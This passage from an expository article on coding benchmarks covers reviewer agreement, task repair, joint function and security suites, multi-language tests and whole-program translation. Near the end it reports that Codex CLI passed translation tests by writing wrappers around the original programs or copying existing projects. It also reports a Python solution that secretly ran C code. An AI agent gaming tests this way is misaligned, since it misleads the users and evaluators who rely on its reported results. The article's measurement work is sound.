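and kappa is (0.615 − 0.546)/(1 − 0.546) = 0.15. The engineers agreed on 40 tasks, when chance alone would have produced about 35.5. Raw agreement can be even more misleading when one answer is very common. Two reviewers who each mark a random 90% of tasks as problematic will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), with a kappa of 0.

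When the engineers compared notes on the 25 disputed tasks, they decided that 21 were faulty, usually because one had noticed a fault that the other had missed. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean that their standards were incompatible. The 21 tasks brought the total to 51 faulty tasks, of which each engineer had found about 80% on average. A single reviewer can thus miss a fifth of the faulty tasks, and nobody knows how many both engineers missed.

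The panel of models caught 49 of the 51 faulty tasks but also rejected 7 of the 14 acceptable ones. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges agreed much more often than the engineers did, on 91% of the tasks in the final validation set, with a kappa of 0.82. Those tasks were unusually clear because Aggarwal and Hu had selected ones where earlier evidence pointed one way or the other. Over all of SWE-bench Verified, the judges' kappa was 0.61. The judges also had to look for only one kind of fault, and two models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

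### Repairing a task and its costs

The simplest remedy for an unstated requirement is to state it, but this changes the task, because a model no longer has to think of the requirement itself. One Julia task in Longtail-SWE asks for a way to merge statistical summaries. Its description grew from 68 words to 401 when it was repaired to cover other cases the tests check, such as missing entries and which value to keep when two summaries conflict.

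A long description can also give away the solution. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks with this fault, including one that told the model which block of code to change. Their engineers therefore had to describe any new behaviour that a test checks, without saying how the human fix produces it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then wrote a solution from the revised text, and the team kept the revision only if this solution passed. A passing solution shows that a person can pass the tests by following the text, but other correct solutions may still fail.

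The engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that automated checks had flagged, about two hours per task. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reduces this work by having language models check every test and people check only a sample of the results.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues also loosen the tests. In the task amoc-193, a program accepts descriptions in one text format and should start accepting another. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions from the old format to the new one, which the task doesn't ask for, so three correct patches failed. The repaired tests accept them. For 63 tasks whose task descriptions stayed the same, the researchers regraded the same patches from Claude Opus 5.5, and pass@1 rose from 29.1% to 67.2%. They did not independently audit the repaired tests, so some of this increase may come from tests that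 are now too lenient.

Checking a test against several accepted solutions makes it easier to notice when the test requires one particular design. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* keeps a new test only if the human fix and every other patch that the researchers have not classed as wrong pass it. The method requires a varied set of correct patches, and an undetected wrong patch in the set can cause a fair test to be discarded.

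Agreement between solutions can also reveal faults in existing tests. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests agents on rebuilding old software, recommends checking the benchmark whenever separately written programs agree with each other but not with the expected result. The paper reports 28 faults in its own grading, 24 of which caused false rejects. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

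Some benchmarks are designed to avoid the problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) bases the instructions and the tests on the same source where possible, such as the official Lua test suite, and its tests use only the program's stated interface. This works best for software with a published standard or detailed documentation, which most GitHub issues lack.

The last option is to retire the task, or even the whole benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit, but for a different reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Retiring single tasks takes little work but changes what the benchmark measures, because large changes are harder to describe completely and more likely to fail the screening. It also uses up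 tasks quickly where few exist. Only 68 of the 202 tasks in Longtail-SWE would have passed the pipeline it is based on, which discards tasks with unclear descriptions or overly specific tests.

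## 2025–2026: separate suites for function and security

The extra suites in the earlier sections mostly recheck whether a program does its task, so if two of them give different verdicts, one is wrong. A suite for another property, such as security, adds a requirement, so its verdict can differ from a functional suite's without either being wrong. For example, a web server that answers every normal request correctly but lets an attacker read other people's files should pass the functional suite and fail the security suite.

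### Server applications in 14 frameworks

In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Security matters because strangers can send requests to a backend. Models implement each of 28 scenarios in 14 frameworks (libraries that supply a backend's basic structure) across six programming languages, which gives 392 tasks.

*AutoBaxBuilder* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes the grading. The model receives a description of the application and a formal list of its endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests. The grader starts the finished program in an isolated container and communicates with it through those endpoints, so the same tests work in every framework. Security experts wrote two test suites for each scenario. The functional tests send requests and check the answers. The security tests carry out real attacks,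 and can also inspect the application's files, database and resource use to see whether an attack worked.

A program solves the task only if it passes all the functional tests and no attack succeeds, which this section calls a joint pass. No finite set of attacks can prove a program secure, so the joint score is an upper limit on the share of programs that both work and are secure.

In the original evaluation, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Models had more trouble writing correct and secure programs in the less popular frameworks. The evaluation used no translated tests, so they can't explain this difference.

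Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 has a published joint score of 56.1%, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026). Farinha also ran a coding agent with Claude Opus 4.7 on all 28 scenarios in two Python frameworks. The agent had 16 joint passes in FastAPI and 18 in Flask, a difference too small to favour either framework.

Von Arx and colleagues have GPT-5 write the scenarios and both suites. Their system checks each new attack by making two matching programs, one with the weakness and one without, and keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the first and fails against the second. A person then needs about 15 minutes to check a scenario, compared with 3 hours to write one. On BaxBench's own scenarios, the generated suites matched or outperformed the experts' suites, so BaxBench had originally rated some programs as more secure than they were.

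### Why an average hides the joint result

Results from Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, show what a benchmark would lose by averaging the two scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, attempted 11 Python tasks five times each, once with only the task description and once with some of the tests as well. Hidden suites then graded the 55 programs from each condition. The paper's percentages give these counts:

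| | Description only: secure | Description only: insecure | With tests: secure | With tests: insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Works** | 49 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
| **Doesn't work** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

With only the description, 51 programs passed the functional suite and 49 passed the security suite. With the tests, 50 passed each. The average of the two pass rates was 90.9% in both conditions, but the number of programs that passed both suites fell from 49 (89.1%) to 45 (81.8%).

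The average counts a program that passes only one suite as half a success. Five working but insecure programs and five secure but broken ones therefore get the same average as five programs that pass both suites and five that pass neither. Only the second group of ten includes programs that a careful developer could use without further work.

If F is the share of programs that work and S the share that are secure, the joint share J can lie anywhere in this range:

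$$\max(0,\;F+S-1)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min(F,S)$$

A model that scores 70% on both suites could have a joint score anywhere from 40% to 70%. In the extreme case, a program that does nothing withstands every attack that needs a working feature, so it could average 50% across the two suites with a joint score of 0.

The joint score also doesn't show which suite a program failed. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues found that sending a model its test failures led it to break eight working programs. The joint score didn't reflect this because those programs were insecure and had already failed. A benchmark that publishes all four counts avoids both problems.

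### The same task for both suites

Some earlier evaluations tested function and security on different tasks, so they could not count the programs that passed both. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be, using the example of SafeCoder, a method for training models to write more secure code. On separate benchmarks, a version of the model CodeLlama trained with SafeCoder wrote much more secure code and seemed to lose no ability. When both suites were run on the same programs, SafeCoder training reduced the share that worked from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 13.8% to 7.4%.

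The training barely raised the share of working programs that were secure, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid code with security risks altogether. Ordinary coding tasks rarely need such code, so a functional benchmark made of them would not detect the loss.

The CWEval benchmark has 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task comes with two kinds of reference solution, one that passes both suites and one that passes only the functional suite. Together they show that the security suite adds a requirement and that a program can meet it while still passing the functional suite. Language models translated many of the tasks between languages, and people checked the results.

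The tests check what a program does when it runs, such as how long it takes or whether it reads memory it shouldn't. Older security benchmarks searched the code for known insecure patterns. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which such a search found a weakness in 18% of a model's programs, while people found it in 74%.

### Current models and five languages

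Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to compare 32 models from seven families, including successive versions within each family. Their main measure is the functionality-security gap, the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and are secure. In the newest flagship models, the gap ranges from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap can understate progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, wrote working programs in 69% of attempts and working, secure ones in 38%, a gap of 31 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 94% and about 66%, a gap of about 28 points, and the change is not statistically significant. But the share of working programs that are insecure has fallen from 45% to 30%. That share is more useful to someone who has a working program and wants to know how likely it is to be insecure.

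Newer model versions are less secure in some respects. Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no integer overflow errors, in which a number grows too large for its type, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate of them among the newest models. Some recent models also replaced a plain text search with a more flexible one that a malicious user can overload. A single security score for each model would hide these changes.

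The verdict also depends on the language. On tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 71% in C and only 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name an accepted method before it will check a signature, so almost every Python program avoided the mistake. A mixed verdict across languages may therefore result from differences between libraries and be a poor measure of how well the model knows each language. Overall, C had the highest share of insecure programs for 27 of the 32 models.

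### Requirements that the task leaves out

Neither CWEval's standard task descriptions nor BaxBench's standard prompt mentions security, so their security suites, like SWE-bench's unfair tests, check for something the model wasn't asked to do. Peng and colleagues left security out on purpose, to imitate a user who knows little about it and wouldn't think to ask. Their scores fairly measure what such a user would get, but they are a poor guide to what the model can do.

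According to Farinha, a model may write an insecure program because it cannot write a secure one or because it fails to infer that the task requires one. BaxBench's alternative prompt, which names the weaknesses the benchmark tests for, raises Claude Opus 4.5's published joint score from 56.1% to 68.6%, so the model could avoid some of those weaknesses when told to. A general reminder to write secure code is less reliable. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it raised the joint score of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 43.2% to 47.1% but lowered that of Llama 3.1 70B from 39.6% to 36.9%.

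Farinha also tested a tool of his own that selects security requirements from a manual, without access to BaxBench's tests, and adds them to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one FastAPI program for each of the 28 scenarios with each prompt:

| Prompt | Working programs | Joint passes | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| With Farinha's requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
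| With the tested weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |

There was only one more joint pass, so most of the rise from 65% to 86% comes from the smaller number of working programs. The security tests also gave incomplete results for 10 of the 28 programs written with Farinha's requirements, compared with 5 for the standard prompt, because more programs rejected the inputs that the attacks need.

Farinha's requirements led to six functional failures on tasks that the model had solved with the standard prompt. He attributes two to coding errors and four to stricter programs. One program required a password of at least eight characters, but the functional test used a shorter one that the task description doesn't mention. Another would not start because the benchmark supplied a secret key of only 11 characters. Here the functional suite penalised sensible security measures and so conflicted with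 the security suite. The benchmark's makers could avoid this by choosing test values that stricter programs would also accept.

### Visible and hidden parts of both suites

Liang and colleagues divided both suites into a visible and a hidden part. They split the tests by type of behaviour, so the hidden tests check the same requirements in different ways, for example with another text encoding or a boundary value. A random split could have put nearly identical tests on both sides.

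They used 31 Python tasks from three benchmarks and models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each row of this table covers 465 programs:

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Description and visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| Description, then all failures on visible tests | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
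| Description, then selected failures on visible tests | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

The failure rate is highest when the model sees the tests from the start, but this doesn't mean that showing them did harm overall. The number of programs that passed both the visible and the hidden tests rose from 201 to 316. A pass on the visible tests simply became weaker evidence, perhaps because the model had aimed at those cases or because it now passed them on harder tasks. (A later section discusses when such a gap amounts to test gaming.)

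One program had to decide whether a web address was acceptable. It passed every visible test for function and security, but in the hidden suite it gave wrong answers for some unusual addresses with user details, encoded punctuation or many subdomains.

In the last two rows, the model could revise its program up to twice after a visible test failed. With selected failures, this turned 80 failing programs into joint passes on the hidden tests and spoiled none that had already passed. But if no visible test reveals a fault, the model receives no message about it, and a larger number of permitted revisions makes no difference. That happened in the DeepSeek experiment with 55 programs. When the model had the tests from the start, all 55 programs passed them, so it never revised anything, and ten failed a hidden suite. (The paper's text says five, but its own percentages imply ten.)

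Only more varied visible tests can help in that situation. The effect sizes are uncertain because the 465 programs cover 31 tasks, so their results are not all independent. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Requirements from code review

A second suite can also test properties other than security. Code reviewers often ask for changes to a patch even if it fixes the bug. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned such requests into tests in *SWE-Gate*. Their benchmark has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, and each task has a functional suite and a suite for one constraint.

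In one task, a function silently accepts a type of data it can't handle. The functional test requires the function to raise an error, and a separate test checks the constraint that the error message must name the unsupported type. A patch that raises an error without naming the type fixes the bug but violates the constraint.

Language models extracted the constraints from real review comments, inserted a similar bug into a different project and wrote the tests. Every task includes one patch that passes only the functional suite and another that passes both, for the same reason as in CWEval. People inspected all the tasks, but the bugs are artificial, so the results may not carry over exactly to real repairs.

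He and colleagues gave each task to four models, with and without a statement of the constraint. The totals without the statement follow from their percentages:

| | Constraint not stated | Constraint stated |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,212 | 1,212 |
| Passed the functional suite | 706 | 644 |
| Passed both suites | 360 | 423 |
| Passed the functional suite but broke the constraint | 346 (49%) | 221 (34%) |

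The 34% is a share of the 644 working patches, and the same failures make up 18% of all attempts. This rate is fairer than the one for unstated constraints, because a developer who doesn't know about a constraint could easily break it too. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, broke a stated constraint in 67 of its 227 working patches.

When the constraint was stated, 63 more repairs passed both suites, but 62 fewer passed the functional suite. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement may have made the repairs more complicated, but they ran each model only once per task in each condition. Judged by the functional suite alone, the models would have appeared to do worse with the extra information.

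## 2026: one set of tests for solutions in many languages

Multi-LCB, the benchmark of Ivanova and colleagues, uses language-neutral tests, so it avoids the translation errors that troubled the suites of 2020–2022.

### Turning function arguments into text

Multi-LCB takes its 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that regularly adds new contest problems and records their release dates. The problems from AtCoder and Codeforces already have language-neutral tests, in which a program reads text from standard input and prints its answer to standard output. LeetCode's tests call a Python function instead. To convert them, a script puts a single value on its own line and a list on one line, with spaces between the items. For a matrix (a list of lists), it writes the number of rows first and then each row on its own line.

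One LeetCode problem has two arguments, a list of enemies' energies and the player's current energy. If they are [3, 2, 2] and 2, the input becomes:

```
3 2 2
2
```

The program should print 3. A matrix such as [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6]] would become:

```
3
1 2
3 4
5 6
```

The tests are identical in every language, but their input is harder to parse in some languages than in others. Python can read the list in one short line. In C++, the usual input operator skips line breaks, and the input doesn't state the length of the list, so the program usually has to read the first line as text and split it. Ivanova and colleagues report that programs in Java, C# and Go crash far more often than those in Python, and suspect that input handling is the reason.

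The converted tests may also be slightly harder in Python. The paper compares 17 of its Python scores with published LiveCodeBench scores. Sixteen are lower, and the average difference over all 17 is 3.2 points. Ivanova and colleagues attribute this to normal variation and conclude that the conversion adds no difficulty. But normal variation should raise about as many scores as it lowers, so something in the new set-up probably reduces the scores by a few points.

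Two earlier benchmarks also used shared tests. xCodeEval runs programs in several languages on Codeforces problems, but is not regularly updated with new ones. Ag-LiveCodeBench-X uses only LiveCodeBench problems that need no conversion, and adds less common languages such as Lua, Julia and Fortran.

### The leading model changes with the language

Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 models on the problems released between February and May 2025, with ten attempts per problem. This table compares two of the strongest models in some of the twelve languages:

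| Language | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, pass@1 | GPT-OSS-120B, pass@1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, pass@10 | GPT-OSS-120B, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.0% | 71.1% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| C++ | 75.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Go | 56.7% | 69.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Rust | 47.7% | 70.5% | 82.4% | 87.8% |
| Ruby | 49.4% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 88.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.0% | 67.8% | 84.5% | 86.2% |

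Qwen3's lead of 2.9 points in Python is about as large as the variation between runs, but its deficit of 22.8 points in Rust is far larger. Someone who chose a model for Rust by its Python score would choose the model that scores lower in Rust.

The average is less informative because the ranking of the models depends on which languages are included. Each model leads in six of the twelve languages, and GPT-OSS-120B has the higher average mainly because of its large leads in Rust and Ruby. Without these two languages, the averages would be 67.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 67.1% for Qwen3.

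Qwen3's weaknesses in Rust and Ruby differ. When it gets ten attempts at each problem, its deficit in Rust shrinks from 22.8 points to 5.4, so it can solve most of the problems but often fails on a given attempt. Its deficit in Ruby shrinks only from 20.8 points to 16.8, because it fails many of the problems on all ten attempts.

### Python overfitting

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that many models overfit to Python. Their clearest example is OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which scores 64.4% in Python, 44.2% in C++ and 2.8% in Rust. Even with ten attempts, it solves only 18.3% of the Rust problems. "Overfitting" may be the wrong word, since it suggests that the Python score overstates the model's ability in Python. The results show only that the ability does not carry over to other languages, as one would expect if the training code was mostly Python.

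The paper also says that models consistently do better in Python than in other languages. This is true on average across all the models, but the five with the highest overall scores all did slightly better in C++ than in Python. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that these five models do better in Python than in C++.

Some low scores may come from the grading environment. GPT-OSS-120B scores between 66% and 73% in ten languages, but only 57.3% in C# and 54.1% in Scala. The appendix lists Scala 2.11.8, which dates from 2016. For C#, it lists Mono 6.12, although the main text says .NET 8. Contest programs often use a priority queue, and .NET added a built-in one in 2021. If the appendix is right, the grader rejects any C# program that uses it. The prompts printed in the paper name the language but not the version, so a model could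 lose points for writing up-to-date code.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has an even stranger pair of scores, 28.8% in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with types added, so a model that can solve a problem in one should usually be able to solve it in the other. The gap seems more likely to come from a technical cause, such as how its JavaScript programs read input, than from a general weakness in JavaScript.

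### Contamination in particular languages

The paper's other main claim is that contamination varies by language. This would happen if a model's training data contained many Python solutions to a problem but few in Rust, for example. A chart by Ivanova and colleagues shows that scores are higher on older problems and drop around the dates when the models' training data ends. But the chart averages all twelve languages, so it cannot show differences between them.

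The appendix charts each language separately, and scores fall over time in all of them. According to the appendix, the cause is probably not specific to any language, which contradicts the main claim. The appendix also raises the possibility that newer problems are simply harder.

The tables are consistent with this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solves 85.6% of the full benchmark in Python and 74.0% of the newest problems, a drop of 11.6 points. In Rust, its score falls from 58.8% to 47.7%, a drop of 11.1 points. If it had memorised mainly Python solutions, its Python score should have fallen further. As with Codex, this doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may translate a remembered Python solution into another language.

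The comparison of the two leading models is also in doubt. The paper gives 5 August 2025 as the approximate end of GPT-OSS-120B's training data, a date after the newest problems came out. OpenAI released the model that same day, so the date may be a mistake. If the date is right, GPT-OSS-120B, which has the best average, could have seen the problems in training.

### The same verdict in seven languages

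PerfArena allows a closer look at single tasks. Rua and colleagues had 13 models write one program for each of 99 LeetCode problems in each of seven languages, and LeetCode's own judge graded them. This gives 1,287 pairs of a model and a problem, with seven verdicts each:

| Verdicts on the seven programs | Pairs | Share | Pairs expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 1,148 | 89.2% | 1,024 |
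| Mixed | 133 | 10.3% | 263 |
| All rejected | 6 | 0.5% | practically 0 |

To see why these failures are not independent, suppose that a model has the same chance p of success in every language and that each result is independent of the others. All seven programs would then pass with probability p⁷. For this to equal 89.2%, p would have to be

$$p = 0.892^{1/7} = 0.984$$

If the failures were independent, the chance that all seven fail would be 0.016⁷, or about 3 in 10 trillion. We would expect no such pairs among 1,287, but there are six.

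The actual success rate was also lower than 98.4%, since the judge accepted 8,720 of the 9,009 programs, or 96.8%. If the results were independent, this rate would give seven acceptances for only 79.6% of the pairs, which is how the last column of the table was calculated. The 289 rejected programs belong to 139 pairs, but if the results were independent, they would be spread over about 263.

Failures therefore cluster, but this may be because some problems are harder for a model than others, not because it makes the same mistake in every language. Suppose that 88% of the pairs are easy and always pass, and that in the other 12% each program has a 73% chance of passing, whatever the language. The overall success rate would be 96.8%, with 89.3% of the pairs accepted in all languages and 10.7% mixed. PerfArena found almost exactly these rates, even though the language has no effect in this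 example.

Only the six pairs that failed in all seven languages don't fit the example, which would produce about one such pair in 80,000. Five of the six come from gpt-5.4-mini and one from gpt-5.6-luna. All six involve problems that LeetCode rates as hard, so these models probably could not solve them in any of the languages.

As Rua and colleagues report, a model usually solves a problem in every language or in none, but almost all of these cases are successes in every language. In 133 of the 139 cases where at least one of a model's programs for a problem failed, the model solved that problem in another language. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve the problem.

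These results may not apply to new or larger tasks. LeetCode's problems and many of their solutions are public, and Rua and colleagues think the models almost certainly saw them in training. On PerfArena's ten compute-heavy programs, the overall success rate was 80.8%, but only 77 of 130 pairs (59.2%) had the same verdict in all seven languages.

### What repeated attempts would add

Each model in PerfArena had only one attempt per problem and language, so a mixed verdict has several possible explanations. Suppose a model's Python program passes and its Java program fails. Twenty attempts in each language could help to separate the explanations:

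| Python | Java | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 pass | 14 of 20 pass | Chance: the model sometimes fails in both languages |
| 20 of 20 pass | 0 of 20 pass, with wrong answers or compile errors | The model makes mistakes in Java, or the Java grading is faulty |
| 20 of 20 pass | 0 of 20 pass, but most pass with a longer limit | The time limit is too short for these Java programs |

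In the second case, a Java solution known to be correct would show whether the model or the grading is at fault. Even a model that fails ten times in a row could have a success rate of up to about 26%, since at that rate it would have roughly a 5% chance of failing all ten (0.74¹⁰).

PerfArena would need twenty attempts only for the 133 mixed pairs and a random sample of the others. The sample should be included because some pairs with seven acceptances may have passed by chance.

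### Equal time limits

Multi-LCB allows 6 seconds per test case in every language. On one PerfArena task, Python took about 51 times as long as C++. At that ratio, a program that needs 0.2 seconds in C++ would need about 10 seconds in Python and fail, even though it uses the same method. A limit long enough for Python might let C++ programs pass with very inefficient methods.

Neither benchmark shows that this hurt slow languages much. C++ is the fastest language in PerfArena but had the highest rejection rate on the LeetCode problems, 4.2%, while TypeScript had the lowest, 2.6%. In Multi-LCB, timeouts were noticeably more common in Java, Rust and Go. The paper calls these slower languages, but they normally run faster than Python, so its other explanation, that the models sometimes write inefficient programs, is more convincing.

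The right time limit depends on what the benchmark should measure. Using the same limit for every language is fair if the user needs an answer within 6 seconds in any language. If the benchmark should test whether the model found an efficient method, each language needs its own limit, for example five times the running time of a good reference solution in that language. Setting these limits requires a reference solution in every language, which language-neutral tests don't otherwise need.

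For the compute-heavy programs, Rua and colleagues avoid the choice by testing correctness and speed separately. They check the output on small inputs, which even slow languages can handle, and measure speed on a larger input. The larger input is chosen so that C++ runs for about a second or more and Python still finishes within the 20-minute limit for a measurement.

Tests on small inputs can miss errors that grow with the size of the task. Two programs by grok-4.6, one in Java and one in PHP, simulate the movement of planets but start with Jupiter in the wrong place. The resulting error was about 0.00000007 in the correctness check, well within the tolerance of 0.000001, but grew to 0.0000014 after 15 million steps, above the tolerance. Rua and colleagues found this by rerunning all 735 accepted programs at full size.

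### Different tasks in each language

SWE-rebench V2 and Longtail-SWE contain repair tasks from real projects in many languages, but each task exists in only one language, so comparing scores across languages can't isolate the effect of the language. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in one language and 40% in another, it may be worse at the second language, but the projects in that language may also be larger, the issues vaguer or the tests stricter. Longtail-SWE's loosened tests showed that strictness alone can matter a lot.

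Longtail-SWE is also limited by its small number of tasks, fewer than 16 per language on average. With 16 tasks, each one changes a language's score by about 6 points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard error of its score is 12.5 points, so a gap of 20 points between two languages could easily be chance.

These benchmarks can still compare two models within one language, because both models get the same tasks. They also test work that contest problems don't, such as finding the right file in a large project. McEval, which uses short problems, has the same limitation because its tasks differ between languages, as Ivanova and colleagues note.

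Setting the same repair in several languages is difficult because the whole project would have to exist in each of them. It is easier to give agents a complete program to build and test it only from the outside. (ProgramBench, covered in the next section, includes an experiment that forces agents to change language.)

### Agents that write programs to write programs

Even with identical tasks and fair limits, a pass doesn't always show that a model can write the language itself. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on EsoLang-Bench, a set of 80 short problems in deliberately strange languages. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. The problems are simple, such as sorting whole numbers, and models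 solve nearly all of them in Python.

The agents could run their programs any number of times. They could submit up to three solutions per problem and had to pass all six hidden tests. Each submission returned only the number of tests passed.

For Brainfuck, the two strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed. A generator can name memory cells and reuse arithmetic code, whereas someone writing Brainfuck directly has to keep track of every cell.

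Sharma and colleagues then changed the conditions. They told the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly, and gave three weaker agents a library of helper code for building generators. The library contained no solved problems or test answers. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80:

| Agent | Normal conditions | Without generators | With helper library |
|---|---|---|---|
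| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | 79 | 29 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 27 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | – | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | – | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | – | 7 |

Without generators, both strong agents solved fewer than half as many problems. Generators in languages other than Python also worked: Opus solved 63 problems when it wrote them in JavaScript and 55 when it wrote them in Rust. Sonnet matched Opus's normal score when given the library, but solved only 12 problems when given written advice to use the same strategy.

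The hidden tests show that the agent, with the tools it has, can submit Brainfuck programs that give the right outputs, but they do not measure how well it writes Brainfuck by hand. For Opus, 27 is a better measure of that skill than 64, although even the 27 includes the benefit of running and correcting programs before submission.

The generator is a good solution for someone who only needs a working program. Programmers rely on compilers in much the same way, and few could write the machine code themselves. But a team that has to maintain the program would also need the Python generator, because 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck are almost impossible to edit. A benchmark for such a team should grade the files the team would maintain.

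The same question can arise in ordinary languages. In PerfArena, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Python program for the planet simulation that compiles C code and runs it. The program was 64 times as fast as the next fastest Python solution. Rua and colleagues counted it as correct but left it out of the speed rankings, since its running time is a poor measure of Python's speed. Tests that check only output could not have detected the C code. A check for unusually fast programs flagged the solution for manual review, but that check could have missed a program that used C without running much faster.

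## 2026: whole programs and partial passes

In 2026, several benchmarks required agents to write large pieces of software, including complete programs that the grader tests only from the outside. A test for a command-line program runs a command, then checks the printed text, the exit code and any files the program created. A test for a web service sends a request and checks the response, as in BaxBench. These tests never call the program's functions, so the same suite works for any language and any internal structure.

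*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) shows a test for DuckDB, a database system. The test writes a small table to a file, with a value of 100 for Alice and 200 for Bob. It then starts the program, imports the file and selects everyone with a value above 150. The output must contain "Bob" but not "Alice". The same test could check a version of DuckDB rewritten in Python or Rust.

### Translating 21 projects

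In RepoMod-Bench, published in February 2026, an agent receives all the source code of a project and has to write an equivalent program in another language. Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMod-Bench*, describe four stages in building a task:

1. **Selection.** They choose an open-source project with a command-line or web interface and enough existing tests of that interface. This excludes most libraries, because other programs call their functions directly, and programs with graphical interfaces.
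2. **Tests.** They convert the project's own tests to a common format and drop any that depend on the implementation, such as tests of internal debugging features.
3. **Configuration.** One file lists the commands that build and run the program. The agent's instructions and the grader both use this file, so they can't disagree about the commands.
4. **Validation.** The original program must pass every test. If a version in another language already exists, they run the tests on that as well.

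Running a second, independent version is the stronger check, because it might fail tests that demand an accidental detail of the original. The original should pass those tests, since they are based on its own behaviour.

The benchmark has 21 projects in eight languages, with 11,616 tests. The smallest project is a 14-line web service and the largest is Qalculate, a calculator with 211,000 lines. The grader copies the tests into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished. The tests are not secret, though, because they come from public projects and the agents had network access to download packages.

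Tests that check only a program's external behavior also can't distinguish a translation from a program that secretly runs the original. In a trial with ten projects, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests but translated only three projects. For five others, it wrote wrappers, small programs that pass each command to the original. For the remaining two, it used an external library or copied an existing project. Li and colleagues prohibited these shortcuts in the instructions for the final evaluation.

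### Averages by project and by test

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best in the final evaluation, with an average pass rate of 48.2%. The average over all four agents fell from 91.3% on the three projects with fewer than 10,000 lines to 66.9% on the seven medium-sized projects and 15.3% on the eleven with more than 50,000 lines. Codex failed all ten tests of one small web service, and the average for small projects would have been 99.7% if it had passed them.

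Agents often stopped long before they had translated a large project. Codex wrote 773 lines to replace the 162,000 lines of Uncrustify, a code formatter. For Taskwarrior, a to-do list program, agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of the 52 or more commands. Even the slowest agent used an average of only 39 minutes of the four hours allowed. Size is probably not the only cause, because some of the large projects also need specialised knowledge. Qalculate, for example, needs a system for symbolic mathematics.

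Li and colleagues calculate a pass rate for each project and average the 21 results. Multiplying each project's pass rate by its number of tests gives the share of all 11,616 tests that an agent passed:

| Agent and model | Average by project | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 29.6% |
| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.0% | 25.5% |
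| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 21.6% |

All the scores are much lower when counted by test, and the leader changes. Three large projects account for 49% of the tests. One of them, bc, is a precision calculator with 1,938 tests. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed about 500 of these, and the other agents passed none. Without bc, Claude Code would lead by test as well, with 32.3% against 30.4%.

The average by project has the opposite weakness, because it gives the six tests of the 14-line web service as much weight as the 2,024 tests of Uncrustify. It is still the better default, because the number of tests depends largely on how the original developers happened to write them. Reporting small and large projects separately, as Li and colleagues also do, makes the result easier to interpret than either overall figure.

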